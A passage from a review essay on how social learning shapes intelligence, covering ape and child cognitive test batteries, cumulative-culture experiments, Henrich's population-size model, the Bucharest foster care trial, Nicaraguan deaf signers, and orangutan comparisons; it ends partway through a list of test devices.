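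Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated some of the objections. They wrote that earlier studies using the same social tasks gave no evidence that apes did worse with a human than with another ape. They had also measured how readily each subject approached new people, objects and rewards. The children were shyer than the apes, and boldness did not correlate with social scores in any of the three species. The apes had grown up in close contact with human caretakers. The children sat behind a Plexiglas window, like some of the apes, so their setting differed less from the apes' cages than it might seem. But each child had a parent in the room, with instructions not to help.

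The results on the physical tasks help in judging these objections. If the apes had been frightened, bored or distracted by the barrier, they should have done badly at finding food under cups as well, but the chimpanzees did not. If only parents of clever children had volunteered in Germany, the children should have been ahead on both the physical and social tasks, but they were ahead only on the social ones. The children had more self-control than the apes, but this is also unlikely to explain their lead, because self-control correlated only with physical scores.

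However, some of the confounds would probably lower social scores in particular. An ape that has never needed to follow a pointing finger is at a disadvantage when asked to follow one, but not when asked to count raisins. Age could have a similar effect. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart, 2020) reports a study in which older chimpanzees did better than younger ones on most of the battery's physical tasks but worse at following a gaze and noticing whether a person was looking. Comparing toddlers with chimpanzees that are 10 years old on average might therefore exaggerate the contrast that the cultural intelligence hypothesis predicts.

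The apes were as good as the children at pointing to show a person where food was, which suggests that they had some idea how to deal with humans. They did worse when a person was trying to inform them. Schubiger and colleagues describe an experiment in which chimpanzees found hidden food more often when the experimenter reached for it like a rival than when the experimenter helpfully pointed at it, although the two versions also differed in other ways. Michael Tomasello, one of the designers of the battery, concludes in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (Tomasello, 2022) that apes understand what others want, see and know, and use this knowledge to compete. The low scores are therefore poor evidence that apes cannot understand others. They may partly reflect that apes don't expect a stranger to tell them where the food is, which would still be an important difference from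 children, who do.

### Apes raised by people

The most direct way to test the effect of upbringing is to raise an ape like a child. A few researchers have done this, but many now consider it unethical because some of the apes suffered badly, either after being separated from the people who raised them or because they had never learned to live with other apes. Panpanzee, a chimpanzee, and Panbanisha, a bonobo, grew up together at a research center in Atlanta. *A Cross-Species Study of Gesture and Its Role in Symbolic Development* describes how their caregivers spoke to them in English, walked in the forest with them, and communicated with them using boards of lexigrams, arbitrary symbols that stand for words.

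Russell, Lyn and Schaeffer (2011), in *The Role of Socio-Communicative Rearing Environments*, compared apes that had a human-like upbringing with apes from ordinary zoo and laboratory settings. The first group did better overall, especially in communication, and scored close to the 2.5-year-old children tested by Herrmann and colleagues. Leavens and colleagues cite an older study with the same pattern. Children were better than apes overall at using a pointing gesture to find hidden objects, but two apes that had grown up in human surroundings, an orangutan named Chantek and a chimpanzee named Erika, did about as well as the children.

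These results show that the scores of sanctuary apes should not be read as the limit of what their species can do, but they don't show that apes and children are equally ready to learn from people. The apes in the older study were between 7 and 23 years old, and the children were 2.5 to 3. Panpanzee and Panbanisha also had daily language tests, which few toddlers have. If an ape needs many years of intensive human company to do what a toddler does at two and a half, then children learn much more from the same company. That is close to the cultural intelligence hypothesis. Leavens and colleagues also accept that although every ape raised closely with people has learned to point, none has learned to speak.

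The timing of early development also suggests that upbringing is only part of the explanation. *What's Special about Human Imitation*, a review of imitation research, reports that human infants can follow a gaze in simple situations by 6 months, while chimpanzees do so by 13 months. Infants also attribute goals to a reaching hand by 6 months. Apes develop similar skills only after two or three years, whether or not people raised them.

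Sanctuary apes might also do poorly on social tasks because many of them lost their mothers. Wobber and Hare (2011), in *Psychological Health of Orphan Bonobos and Chimpanzees in African Sanctuaries*, compared 14 orphans with 14 apes raised by their mothers and found no difference on nine social tasks. The orphans did worse on physical tasks, mainly because of one task about choosing tools. If this result holds more widely, losing a mother would have lowered the apes' physical scores, not their social ones, and so could not explain a social gap. However, the samples were small, and doing well with a human experimenter doesn't show that an ape gets along with other apes. *Early social deprivation negatively affects social skill acquisition* (2014) reports that orphaned chimpanzees had weaker social skills, based on how they played with one another.

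The quality of care may matter more than who provides it. *Emotional engagements predict and enhance social cognition in young chimpanzees* describes two groups of chimpanzees that humans had raised in nurseries. The groups differed significantly in cooperation and in joint attention (attending to something together with someone else). Both groups grew up without mothers, so the most likely explanation is how their caregivers treated them. On present evidence, upbringing accounts for some of the social gap between toddlers and sanctuary apes, but nobody knows how much. Boesch (2020) notes that researchers still lack the data to say how much of an animal's cognition comes from its environment.

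### Monkeys, lemurs and ravens

Other researchers have since given the battery to many more species, and the results raise doubts about what it measures. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 13 long-tailed macaques and 5 olive baboons. The monkeys' brains are less than half the size of a chimpanzee's, but they did about as well as apes on most scales. Chimpanzees did better than macaques on spatial tasks and better than both monkey species on causality, but the causality difference disappeared without the stick task, which no monkey solved. The macaques did significantly better than chimpanzees and orangutans on theory of mind.

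Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler (2020), in *The lemur baseline*, gave the same tests to three species of lemur, whose ancestors split from those of monkeys and apes about 60 million years ago. The lemurs did worse than apes on physical tasks but did not differ from monkeys or apes on social tasks overall. Ring-tailed lemurs got 84% on the intentions task, compared with 85% for the children and 59% for the chimpanzees. Even gray mouse lemurs, which forage alone and have brains of 1.6 cubic centimeters compared with a chimpanzee's 368, got 71%.

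A mouse lemur is very unlikely to understand people's intentions better than a chimpanzee does. Fichtel and colleagues suggest, as Schmitt and colleagues had for monkeys, that an animal can solve the intentions task just by choosing the cup that the person's hand kept moving toward. Following a gaze may likewise need only a reflex to look where others look. This doesn't explain why chimpanzees did so poorly on the intentions task, a result Fichtel and colleagues call puzzling. But because these simpler strategies may be enough, a high score on the theory of mind scale is not good evidence of a theory of mind, in children or in lemurs.

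The social learning task has the opposite problem. No lemur or macaque copied the demonstrated method, and only one baboon did, once, although researchers have seen lemurs and macaques learn from one another in other settings. The task requires handling a tube or a stick, which is awkward for an animal without a good grip, and the demonstrator is human. Schubiger and colleagues add that children tend to copy adults even when a step is unnecessary, so a task that rewards faithful copying suits them particularly well. Tomasello's early experiments led to the conclusion that children imitate while chimpanzees find their own way to the same result, but he wrote in a 2018 retrospective that later research had required softening that contrast.

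Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, adapted the battery for beaks and gave it to eight hand-raised ravens at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months of age. The ravens' scores hardly changed after four months and were similar to those of adult apes on everything except spatial tasks, which is surprising for a bird that hides food and has to find it again. With only eight birds, though, the similar scores are weak evidence that ravens and apes have equal abilities or that ravens stop improving after four months. Four species of parrot did far worse on the same kind of tests, mostly scoring no better than chance, although parrots have done well in other studies. Pika and colleagues point out that the ravens worked with the two people who had raised them, while the parrots worked with people who had not raised them. If familiarity with the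 experimenter explains much of this difference, it could also have had a large effect on the scores of sanctuary apes.

Schmitt and colleagues thought their results supported the idea that social intelligence evolved unusually fast in humans, since it seemed to have changed little between monkeys and apes. That is possible, but a test too insensitive to detect a difference between monkeys and apes would give the same result. Schubiger and colleagues favor this second explanation, because nearly all primates do well on many of the tasks and nearly all fail a few. The battery can still detect some differences between close relatives. In *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees*, Herrmann, Hare and colleagues (2010) found that bonobos did better on theory of mind tasks and chimpanzees did better on tasks involving tools and physical causes. This fits the bonobos' more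 tolerant social life and the chimpanzees' greater reliance on tools to get food. Chimpanzees retested after two years also got fairly stable scores, so the battery measures something consistent.

It is less clear whether the abilities these tests measure divide neatly into physical and social. Pika and colleagues cite a later reanalysis of the original data on chimpanzees and children, which looked at whether individuals who did well on one task did well on others. It found a cluster of spatial skills but no support for the split into two domains. The children's lead on the social tasks still stands, since a group can be ahead on several tasks that have little in common. But the reanalysis makes it harder to claim that humans evolved one distinct ability that the social tasks measure.

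These problems make the battery a poor measure of how well chimpanzees understand one another. The results also don't support the idea that group life made primates socially clever, since orangutans and mouse lemurs, which live mostly alone in the wild, did about as well on the social tasks as chimpanzees. The battery is a better measure of how readily a subject copies a human adult or uses information the adult offers. Toddlers do this remarkably well, and that readiness is the part of the cultural intelligence hypothesis that matters most for how children become intelligent.

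### Children and apes of the same age

In *Differences in the early cognitive development of children and great apes*, Wobber, Herrmann and colleagues addressed the objection about age by giving 14 tasks to 48 children between 2 and 4 years old and to 42 chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages. They then followed 44 young apes for three years. At 2, the children and apes did about equally well on physical tasks, but the children were already ahead on social ones. By 4, the children were ahead on physical tasks too and had extended their social lead, while the apes' physical scores had barely risen. Children and apes differed more in how their social skills developed than in how their physical skills did, and the three-year data from the apes supported this. The social gap in the original study was therefore not just a result of comparing toddlers with adult apes.

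The cultural intelligence hypothesis predicts this order, with social skills developing first and other skills later. But the order doesn't show that the early social skills caused the later gains. Children between 2 and 4 also learn a great deal of language, and their brains are still growing fast. The view that humans have more general intelligence also fits these results reasonably well if general ability matures slowly. The prediction that children would be equally far ahead in both domains at 2.5 came from a demanding version of that view. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know whether children who learn less from others also fall behind on tasks with objects, which they can't learn from comparing species.

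The source of the early social lead is also uncertain. Herrmann and colleagues attributed it to skills that humans evolved for living in cultural groups. Kliesch (2025), in *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans*, proposes that much of it develops in the first year of life because babies are so helpless. As Moore (2025) summarizes the idea in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, a curious young chimpanzee can go and explore for itself, but a human baby is alert long before it can move around, so it spends months watching its caregivers. By the time it can crawl, it has the habit of learning about the world through them. On this account, humans did not need to evolve a special ability to read minds. Slow motor development and an attentive caregiver would explain much of the lead. They would also explain why apes raised with people change but do not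 come to behave like children, since a young ape can still wander off.

Both explanations concern what human children are adapted to learn from, and the battery and its successors are informative about that. They provide much less evidence about whether general intelligence requires social interaction. Herrmann and colleagues remark in passing that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human cognitive skills. Their experiment could not test this claim, because every child in it had a family and a language. Children deprived of normal care offer more direct evidence. Even if the claim is true of children, the reason could be that human brains evolved to rely on teachers who were always there, and a mind with a different history might not need them.

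## A three-stage puzzle box and how culture accumulates

Cumulative culture is knowledge and technique, such as kayak building and calculus, that build up over generations beyond what one individual could invent alone. A child who readily copies adults can end up knowing far more than any one adult ever worked out. The difference between an educated adult and a chimpanzee therefore partly reflects what each had available to learn. Other animals also learn from one another, but their skills rarely seem to build up in this way, and researchers have tried to find out why.

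### Carrots, apples and grapes

Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, built a box that opened in three stages. Sliding a door sideways gave access to the first reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further, to a better reward, and turning a dial let it slide further still, to the best one. Chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys got carrot, apple and grape, in that order. Children got stickers, from small stars up to smiling faces on a glittery background.

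The team gave the box to whole groups so that one member's discovery could spread to the others. Thirty-five children aged 3 and 4 took part, in eight groups at Scottish nurseries, and each group had the box for 2.5 hours. Fifteen children reached the third stage, four got as far as the second, eight got as far as the first, and eight never opened the box. Four groups of chimpanzees in Texas, 33 animals in all, had 30 hours per group. One chimpanzee reached the third stage and four more reached the second. A group of 22 capuchins in France, five of which left before the second year of testing, had 53 hours. Two capuchins reached the second stage and none reached the third.

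Dean and colleagues also tested whether the chimpanzees had only lacked a good example to follow. They took one female from each of four more groups, trained her to open all three stages, and returned her to her group. These females reached the third stage about 150 times per three-hour session, for eight sessions. The researchers found no sign that any other chimpanzee learned to open the second or third stage from them.

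The children worked on the box together. They told one another how it worked ("push that button there") on 23 occasions and tended to copy what they had just seen another child do. Nearly half of them gave away stickers they had won, 215 times in all. The researchers saw no direct teaching or gifts among the chimpanzees or capuchins, and much less copying. The table shows how many children at each stage had each kind of social support.

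| Highest stage reached | Children | Received teaching | Mostly copied what they had seen | Received a gift | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| First | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Third | 15 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 0 |

Dean and colleagues concluded that cumulative culture depends on teaching, imitation and generosity together. They found no support for several rival explanations, including that thieves discouraged the animals that solved the box, or that dominant animals kept the others away from it.

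The link between support and success is weaker evidence than it looks, because success also makes support possible. Children can teach each other to use the dial only after someone in the group has worked it out, and they can give away only stickers that the group has won. Children in successful groups would therefore get more support even if it did nothing for them. Two of the eight groups took little interest in the box, so their members had little chance to open it or to learn from one another. Dean and colleagues thought a hidden third factor improbable, because the teacher or giver is a different child from the one who benefits, but being in a lively group could affect both children. According to the news report *Is sharing the key to advanced society?* (2012), the anthropologist Clark Barrett and a colleague similarly suggested that abilities the team had not measured, such as sensing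 when a companion needs help, might explain the results. In National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, the primatologist Victoria Horner wondered whether the children would have been as easygoing if the rewards had been candy instead of stickers.

*Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect* objects that the study also didn't test children alone. Without that baseline, the study can't show that a group achieved anything a single child could not. One chimpanzee reached the third stage with no trained companion to watch, so an individual could find the solution. The experiment instead measured how well a solution spreads, which is one ingredient of cumulative culture. The children's lead in this was so large that the problems with the correlations hardly affect it.

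Cumulative culture may also depend on willingness to change methods. Dean and colleagues saw no sign that chimpanzees stopped exploring once they had a solution that worked. However, in *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, most chimpanzees that had practiced a laborious way of opening a box kept using it after seeing a better one, and switched only when the researchers made the old way much worse. Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022) gave a similar choice to 167 children aged 3 to 5 in *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, and most switched.

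### How many learners a skill needs

Copying preserves what people already know, and invention adds to it. Without copying, each invention is lost when its inventor dies. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) explains mathematically why the number of learners also matters.

Suppose that *N* people each try to learn a skill, such as making fishing nets, from the best net maker of the previous generation. Most of them will do worse than their teacher, and the typical learner falls short by an amount *a*. But their results vary, by an amount *b*, and now and then a lucky mistake or experiment makes someone better than the teacher. The next generation then copies the best of these learners. The more people try, the further the best of them is likely to stand above the typical one. Henrich assumed that results follow a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, for which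 the best of *N* attempts beats the typical one by *b*(0.577 + ln *N*) on average. Subtracting the loss in copying gives the change per generation:

change in average skill = −*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill grows only if ln *N* is greater than *a*/*b* − 0.577. With *a* = 7 and *b* = 1, ln *N* has to exceed 6.423, so the population needs more than about 616 learners. A population of 1,000 would gain 0.48 units of skill per generation, while one of 500 would lose 0.21. The threshold rises steeply with difficulty. An easier skill with *a*/*b* = 5 needs about 83 learners, and a harder one with *a*/*b* = 9 needs about 4,550.

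Accurate copying lowers the threshold because it reduces *a*. Variation between learners also lowers it, because every improvement in the model starts with a learner doing something different from the teacher. If everyone copied perfectly, *a* and *b* would both be zero and the skill would never change.

Henrich used the model to explain the loss of tools in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Europeans later recorded a toolkit of about 24 items there, while Aboriginal people on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Tasmanians had once made bone tools, but these disappear from the archaeological record about 3,500 years ago. Henrich started with an estimated population of 4,000, allowed for the division of labor between men and women, excluded children and older people, and arrived at about 800 learners for a given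 skill. With 800 learners, the formula implies that skills with *a*/*b* below about 7.3 would improve and harder ones would decay. That would fit the evidence that Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer while bone tools vanished. But Henrich had no measurements of *a* or *b* for real tools, so the model shows only how isolation could have caused the losses.

### The dispute over population size

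Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, rejected both the model and the example. In the model, large populations have an advantage because everyone copies the best practitioner. If learners copy only their parents, or whatever most people do, the advantage disappears, and several studies of small-scale societies suggest that people learn mainly from their parents. They also argued that bone points are the only tools Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easier to produce than the woven baskets and bark canoes Tasmanians made later. Looking beyond Tasmania, they found eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one other explanation for cultural complexity. Only two found the predicted link with population size, and four found a link only with environmental risk.

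Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that people usually learn from their parents first, then change their ways if they see someone doing better. Henrich's original paper had already covered this case. If a share *p* of learners copy the best practitioner and the rest copy their parents, skill changes at *p* times the original rate and the threshold stays the same. The calculation assumes, a little too conveniently, that people who copy their parents lose no skill on average. But even if they lose as much as people who copy an expert, growth requires only about 616 learners to copy the best. If half of all learners did so, a population of about 1,230 would be enough. The objection therefore fails for a society in which many people seek out experts, though it holds if nobody does. Vaesen's earlier paper, *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and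 Demography* (2012), found that Henrich's model largely held up under different assumptions.

The reply to the eight studies is less satisfying. Henrich and colleagues argued that these studies counted the wrong people, because what matters is how many people share information, and a small group in regular contact with its neighbors shares information with many people outside the group. This reading of the model is correct, but it makes the model hard to refute unless someone measures the contact between groups. Henrich and colleagues left the details of the Tasmanian case for another paper.

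Their stronger evidence came from laboratory experiments in which larger or better connected groups built up more skill, though results from such experiments are mixed. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Reply to Martens*, defended an experiment in which larger populations did not accumulate more, but accepted that the result might have been different if participants had had cues such as prestige to show them whom to copy. The effect of population size also depends on how complexity is defined. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found a much smaller effect when they used a definition by the social scientist Herbert Simon, which concerns how far the parts of a thing depend on one another. More learners can help a skill to accumulate, but it remains doubtful that population size explains much of prehistory.

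### Skills that chimpanzees and bumblebees did not invent

Two experiments published in March 2024 cast doubt on the claim that only humans can learn from others something they could not have invented themselves. The claim follows from some researchers' view that apes never copy know-how. They think a young chimpanzee may notice from others that nuts are worth its attention, but works out how to crack them for itself.

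van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, worked with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a box, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer against a spring, hold it open, put the ball in and let the drawer close. The boxes stood in the enclosures for three months with about 75 balls lying around, and nobody succeeded. They then stood there for another eight months, less closely watched, and the caretakers never found a ball inside. The researchers trained one female in each group and let her use the box in front of the others. Over the next two months, 14 of the other 64 chimpanzees learned to operate it. Each had seen at least nine successes first, and the order in which they learned followed who had watched whom. Watching was no guarantee, since one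 chimpanzee saw 289 successes and never learned.

In Dean and colleagues' study, by contrast, chimpanzees learned nothing past the first stage from trained companions. The difference may be partly due to time, since the Zambian groups had 78 hours with a trained companion and the Texan groups had 24. The design of the box in Zambia may also have helped, because a chimpanzee needed a new ball after every success and had to walk away to get one, which let others try. Horner said in 2012 that chimpanzees might simply need more time and demonstrations than children do, and the new results support that.

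Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, gave bumblebees a box with two tabs. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, without a reward, before it could push a red tab and reach sugar solution. Three colonies without a trained bee had access to closed boxes for 36 to 72 hours in total, over 12 to 24 days, and no bee opened one. Even training bees was difficult and required a temporary reward under the blue tab. Yet 5 of 15 untrained bees learned the whole sequence by foraging alongside a trained one, without getting a reward for the first step.

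The bees probably didn't need to understand what they saw. Some trained bees squeezed past both tabs in one movement, while others pushed the tabs separately. All five bees that learned had a partner that squeezed, and none of the five whose partner pushed the tabs separately learned. Bridges and colleagues suggest that a bee following close behind a squeezing partner made the same movement as a result. If so, an animal doesn't need anything like human imitation to acquire a skill it would not have invented.

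An animal's failure to invent a solution does not prove that it could not invent one. The bees' failure is fairly convincing, because one earlier study found that bumblebees forage for only about eight days on average, and these colonies had longer than that. Chimpanzees live for decades, so a few months of failure is weaker evidence. Van Leeuwen and colleagues also acknowledge that their chimpanzees may have learned which objects mattered and where, rather than copying a technique. In another test at the same sanctuary, described in *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn*, four chimpanzees did not learn to make and use sharp stone tools under any of six kinds of instruction, though four is a very small sample.

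Neither 2024 experiment shows animals accumulating culture. Humans designed the solutions and taught them to the first animals, and no learner improved on what it had learned. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) distinguishes a core set of criteria, which some animals may meet, from an extended set that researchers have seen only in humans. The core criteria require that an improvement arises and spreads by social learning, and that this happens repeatedly. Homing pigeons may meet them, since pairs found efficient routes faster when researchers kept replacing one member with a newcomer, but a single pigeon could in principle have found the same route. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* reports Boesch's argument that some wild chimpanzee techniques, such as extracting honey from underground nests, have a cumulative history, but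 nobody has observed it developing. The claim that only humans can learn what they would not have invented now looks wrong, or at least much too strong, though as far as anyone knows, only humans have built many such steps on one another.

### Culture as a reason for large brains

Culture may also have affected how brains evolved. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues simulated this in 2018 in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*. In their model, a larger brain puts its owner at a disadvantage but can hold more useful knowledge, which improves survival. Individuals can learn alone or from others, and groups that know more can support more members. As a result, brain size, group size and knowledge often increased together. This offers another explanation for the link between brain size and group size across primates that doesn't depend on individuals outwitting rivals.

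The runaway growth that human ancestors seem to have experienced appeared only in a narrow range of conditions. Copying had to be accurate, the environment had to reward knowledge, and individuals had to learn well enough alone to discover things worth copying. The simulation shows only that this process could happen, and its designers knew the pattern across species that they hoped to reproduce. Still, even in a model built to show the power of culture, runaway growth depended partly on solitary learning.

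The primatologists Carel van Schaik and Judith Burkart suggested in 2011 that the influence also runs the other way. Learning from a companion and learning by experiment both depend on abilities such as attention, memory and self-control, so if evolution favors animals that learn well from others, it should also make them better at learning alone. Species that are good at one should then be good at the other, and one way to test this is to compare more and less sociable orangutans. If van Schaik and Burkart are right, social life could have been necessary for the evolution of an ability that an animal can use alone.

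### What belongs to the population

Henrich describes how the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. Probably no single person could have invented the whole procedure, so in that sense the skill belonged to the population. But an arrow maker who had learned the procedure could carry it out alone. He could also have learned other things alone, and nothing in the evidence on cumulative culture suggests otherwise.

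The same distinction applies to Henrich's model, which assumes that people everywhere have the same learning abilities. A person in a population of 500 learners is therefore as intelligent as one in a population of 1,000. The larger population has better nets because it has more chances to improve on them. The model doesn't show whether a child needs company to become intelligent.

The need for many learners also comes partly from how humans pass on skills. People die, and each new learner has to reconstruct a skill from what a teacher does and says, so parts of it can be lost. Writing reduces this loss because readers can learn from people who died long ago. A computer program can avoid it entirely by saving an exact copy of its best version and continuing from there. A thousand attempts by one program could therefore replace a thousand learners, provided the program had a way to tell which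 attempts were better.

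## Children and animals that grow up with little social contact

If children need other people to become intelligent, those who get too little care and conversation should fall behind in reasoning as well as in social skills. The famous cases of children found living wild, or locked in a room for years, can't settle the question. There are very few such cases, most of the children also went through hunger or violence, and nobody knows how they would have turned out otherwise. Researchers got much better evidence from Romanian orphanages, where they ran a randomized trial.

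### The Bucharest trial

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project began in the early 2000s with 136 children aged 6 to 31 months, who lived in six institutions after their parents abandoned them at birth or soon after. The researchers drew numbers from a hat to assign half the children to foster families and half to "care as usual", which at first mostly meant staying in the institution. Bucharest had almost no foster care at the time, so the researchers recruited 56 families themselves. Random assignment avoided a weakness of earlier studies, which had compared adopted children with those left behind even though adoptive parents may have chosen the healthier ones.

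*Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* (Humphreys, King and colleagues, 2022) reports IQ scores at age 18 for 95 of the original children and 40 young people from the community who had never lived in an institution. The table shows the average scores, on a scale where 100 is the norm.

| | Care as usual | Foster care | Never in an institution |
|---|---|---|---|
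| Overall IQ | 64.7 | 73.5 | 94.8 |
| Verbal comprehension | 65.9 | 76.4 | 95.0 |
| Processing speed | 71.9 | 79.2 | 95.7 |
| Perceptual reasoning | 71.3 | 76.8 | 96.0 |
| Working memory | 74.4 | 81.8 | 97.0 |

Foster care raised overall IQ by about 9 points, and the gain was still there nearly 14 years after the trial ended, even though gains from early childhood programs often fade. The largest gain was in verbal comprehension. The gains in perceptual reasoning and working memory were not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to show that foster care helped some abilities more than others.

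The 9 points probably understate how much a family helps. Humphreys and colleagues analyzed every child in the group they were randomly assigned to, wherever the child later lived. Romania was closing its institutions, and all but 13 of the care-as-usual children had moved to a family by age 18. More than half of the foster children had left their original foster family. The trial therefore mostly compared children who got a family early with children who got one later.

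Age at placement mattered, though how much is uncertain. Children entered foster care between 7 and 33 months of age, and each month of delay was associated with an IQ about 0.8 points lower at age 18, or roughly 10 points for a year's delay. But the relationship was only borderline significant and explained 6% of the variation. It had looked stronger at age three and a half, when children placed before 18 months averaged 94 on a developmental test and those placed after 30 months averaged 80. One explanation is a sensitive period, an age after which the brain recovers less easily. Another is that harm builds up with time in an institution, and children placed later had spent longer in one.

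*The impact of early life experiences on inhibitory control and working memory* (2024), a smaller study without random assignment, compared children who entered institutions at different ages. Those who entered at about 7 months, on average, did worst on tests of self-control and memory. Those who entered at about 4 years did not differ significantly from children who had never lived in an institution, although both groups of entrants had stayed a little over a year. With only 29 late entrants, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

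More recent analyses have measured outcomes other than IQ. *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study of practical skills, such as self-care and communication, at about age 18. The foster care group functioned at the level of a typical 15-year-old and the care-as-usual group at the level of a 12-year-old. *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care* (Mens, Jopling and colleagues, 2026), which covers the latest follow-up, reports that at about age 22 the foster care group had a higher body mass index and larger waists, so moving to a family was not better for them in every respect.

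### What the orphanages lacked

The children in the institutions were hardly ever alone. They lived with other children and a changing staff, and they all ate and slept on the same schedule. But they had no adult who knew them and responded to them, so they also missed most of the conversation, play and exploring that toddlers usually have.

Some of the institutionalized children's disadvantages may not have come from the institutions. These children weighed about 2.8 kilograms at birth, compared with 3.3 for the community children, and the researchers knew little about their mothers' health in pregnancy. The gap of roughly 26 points between children who had lived in an institution and those who had not is therefore a poor measure of the institutions' effect. The 9-point gap between the randomized groups doesn't have this weakness.

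Humphreys and colleagues tested whether differences in early care could explain why foster care raised IQ. Observers' ratings of how well caregivers treated each child explained 49% of the gain. Attachment security, meaning how far the child used the caregiver as a safe base, explained 71%. The two overlap, since good care makes attachment more secure. Height, weight and head size did not explain the gain, which counts against better food as the main cause. But the study did not assign caregiving quality at random, and a bright, lively toddler may get better care from a foster mother. Humphreys and colleagues accept that nutrition, schools and neighborhoods could also have contributed.

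Attentive care in early childhood makes children more intelligent, at least compared with growing up in an orphanage. It is much less clear whether the relationship with the caregiver causes this, or the talk, toys and outings that come with it.

### Deaf adults with families but little language

Many deaf people in Nicaragua grew up in hearing families who included them in daily life but shared no full language with them. When a school in Managua brought deaf children together in the late 1970s, the pupils began to create their own language, now called Nicaraguan Sign Language. The first pupils' version was fairly simple. Younger children who joined in the following years made it much richer, adding more ways to talk about what people think and know.

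Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, tested whether signers from both generations understood that a person can believe something untrue. In the task, described in Scientific American's *Ability to Guess Others' Thoughts Tied to Language Proficiency*, signers saw pictures of two boys putting a toy under a bed, then one boy leaving and the other moving the toy. To complete the story, they chose a picture of the boy who had left looking either under the bed or in the new place. Most children can solve such problems by age 4 or 5. The adults who had learned the early version of the language used few signs for mental states and generally failed. Two years later, many of them had learned such signs from younger signers, and their scores had risen. Pyers and Senghas concluded that learning language drives this kind of understanding, beyond the effect of social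 experience.

The adults had lived among other people for decades, so social experience alone was not enough for them to pass the false belief test. They probably didn't fail mainly because they misunderstood the instructions. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025) notes that deaf children with delayed language are late to pass even when the test uses as few words as possible.

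Later results make the recovery look less complete. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested six signers from the first generation. Five of them had taken the same kind of test ten years before and had not improved. Gagne and Coppola also tested four homesigners, deaf adults aged 26 to 35 who had never learned an established language and communicated in gestures they had largely invented. Each participant saw three plates of cookies, chose the fullest, and then discovered that its four cookies were fake. They then predicted which plate a newcomer would choose, and a correct answer earned a small payment. All four homesigners predicted the plate with two real cookies, as if the newcomer already knew about the trick. They also failed a similar test with a matchbox that contained a key.

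However, the comparison group also did badly. Of eight hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling, only four passed the cookie test and three passed the matchbox test. The homesigners had very little schooling too, which could partly explain why they failed. The sample was also tiny. If the four people who passed the cookie test had been picked at random from these twelve, all four would have been Spanish speakers about one time in seven. The case for language rests more on the whole series of studies, including *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not* (Gagne, Goico and colleagues, 2018), than on this one experiment.

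The difficulty did not extend to every social skill. The homesigners did as well as the other groups at working out what another person could see and how an object looked from the other side of a table. Gagne and Coppola describe them as sociable and at ease with strangers. First-generation signers told stories from several characters' points of view as readily as younger signers did, according to *Referential shift in Nicaraguan Sign Language*. Tager-Flusberg (2011) points out in *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind* that they may also have had an unspoken grasp of false beliefs that a test of eye movements could reveal, but nobody had tried one.

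Limited language may hold back more than social understanding. Drake (2010), in *Shusterman's Study Featured in National Academy of Sciences Publication*, describes research on Nicaraguan signers finding that some spatial skills depend on having words for spatial relations. In 2011, Elizabet Spaepen, Marie Coppola and colleagues reported that adult homesigners in Nicaragua could not reliably represent exact numbers above about three. Language therefore seems to help people think about objects as well as about one another. People normally learn language from others, but a child who had company and no usable language would still miss that help.

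### Orangutans from Sumatra and Borneo

Comparing two orangutan species can help test the effects of ancestry rather than upbringing. In the wild, Sumatran orangutans spend more time together than Bornean ones and tolerate one another better, so their young have more chances to learn by watching. Van Schaik and Burkart proposed that, over evolutionary time, social learning also improves a species' ability to learn alone. If so, Sumatran orangutans should be better than Bornean ones at solving problems by themselves, even when both grow up in the same conditions.

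Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, tested this with 19 Sumatran and 14 Bornean orangutans in nine European zoos. All were born in zoos and raised by their mothers. They worked alone on four devices:

- a clear box with fruit visible behind a hole too small for it, and a large opening half a meter away
- a board with honey in two channels, one reachable with a stick and the other only with a bendable rope
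- a set of tubes in which pushing food the wrong way dropped it into a trap
- a board of black and white lids with food under one color, which later switched to the other

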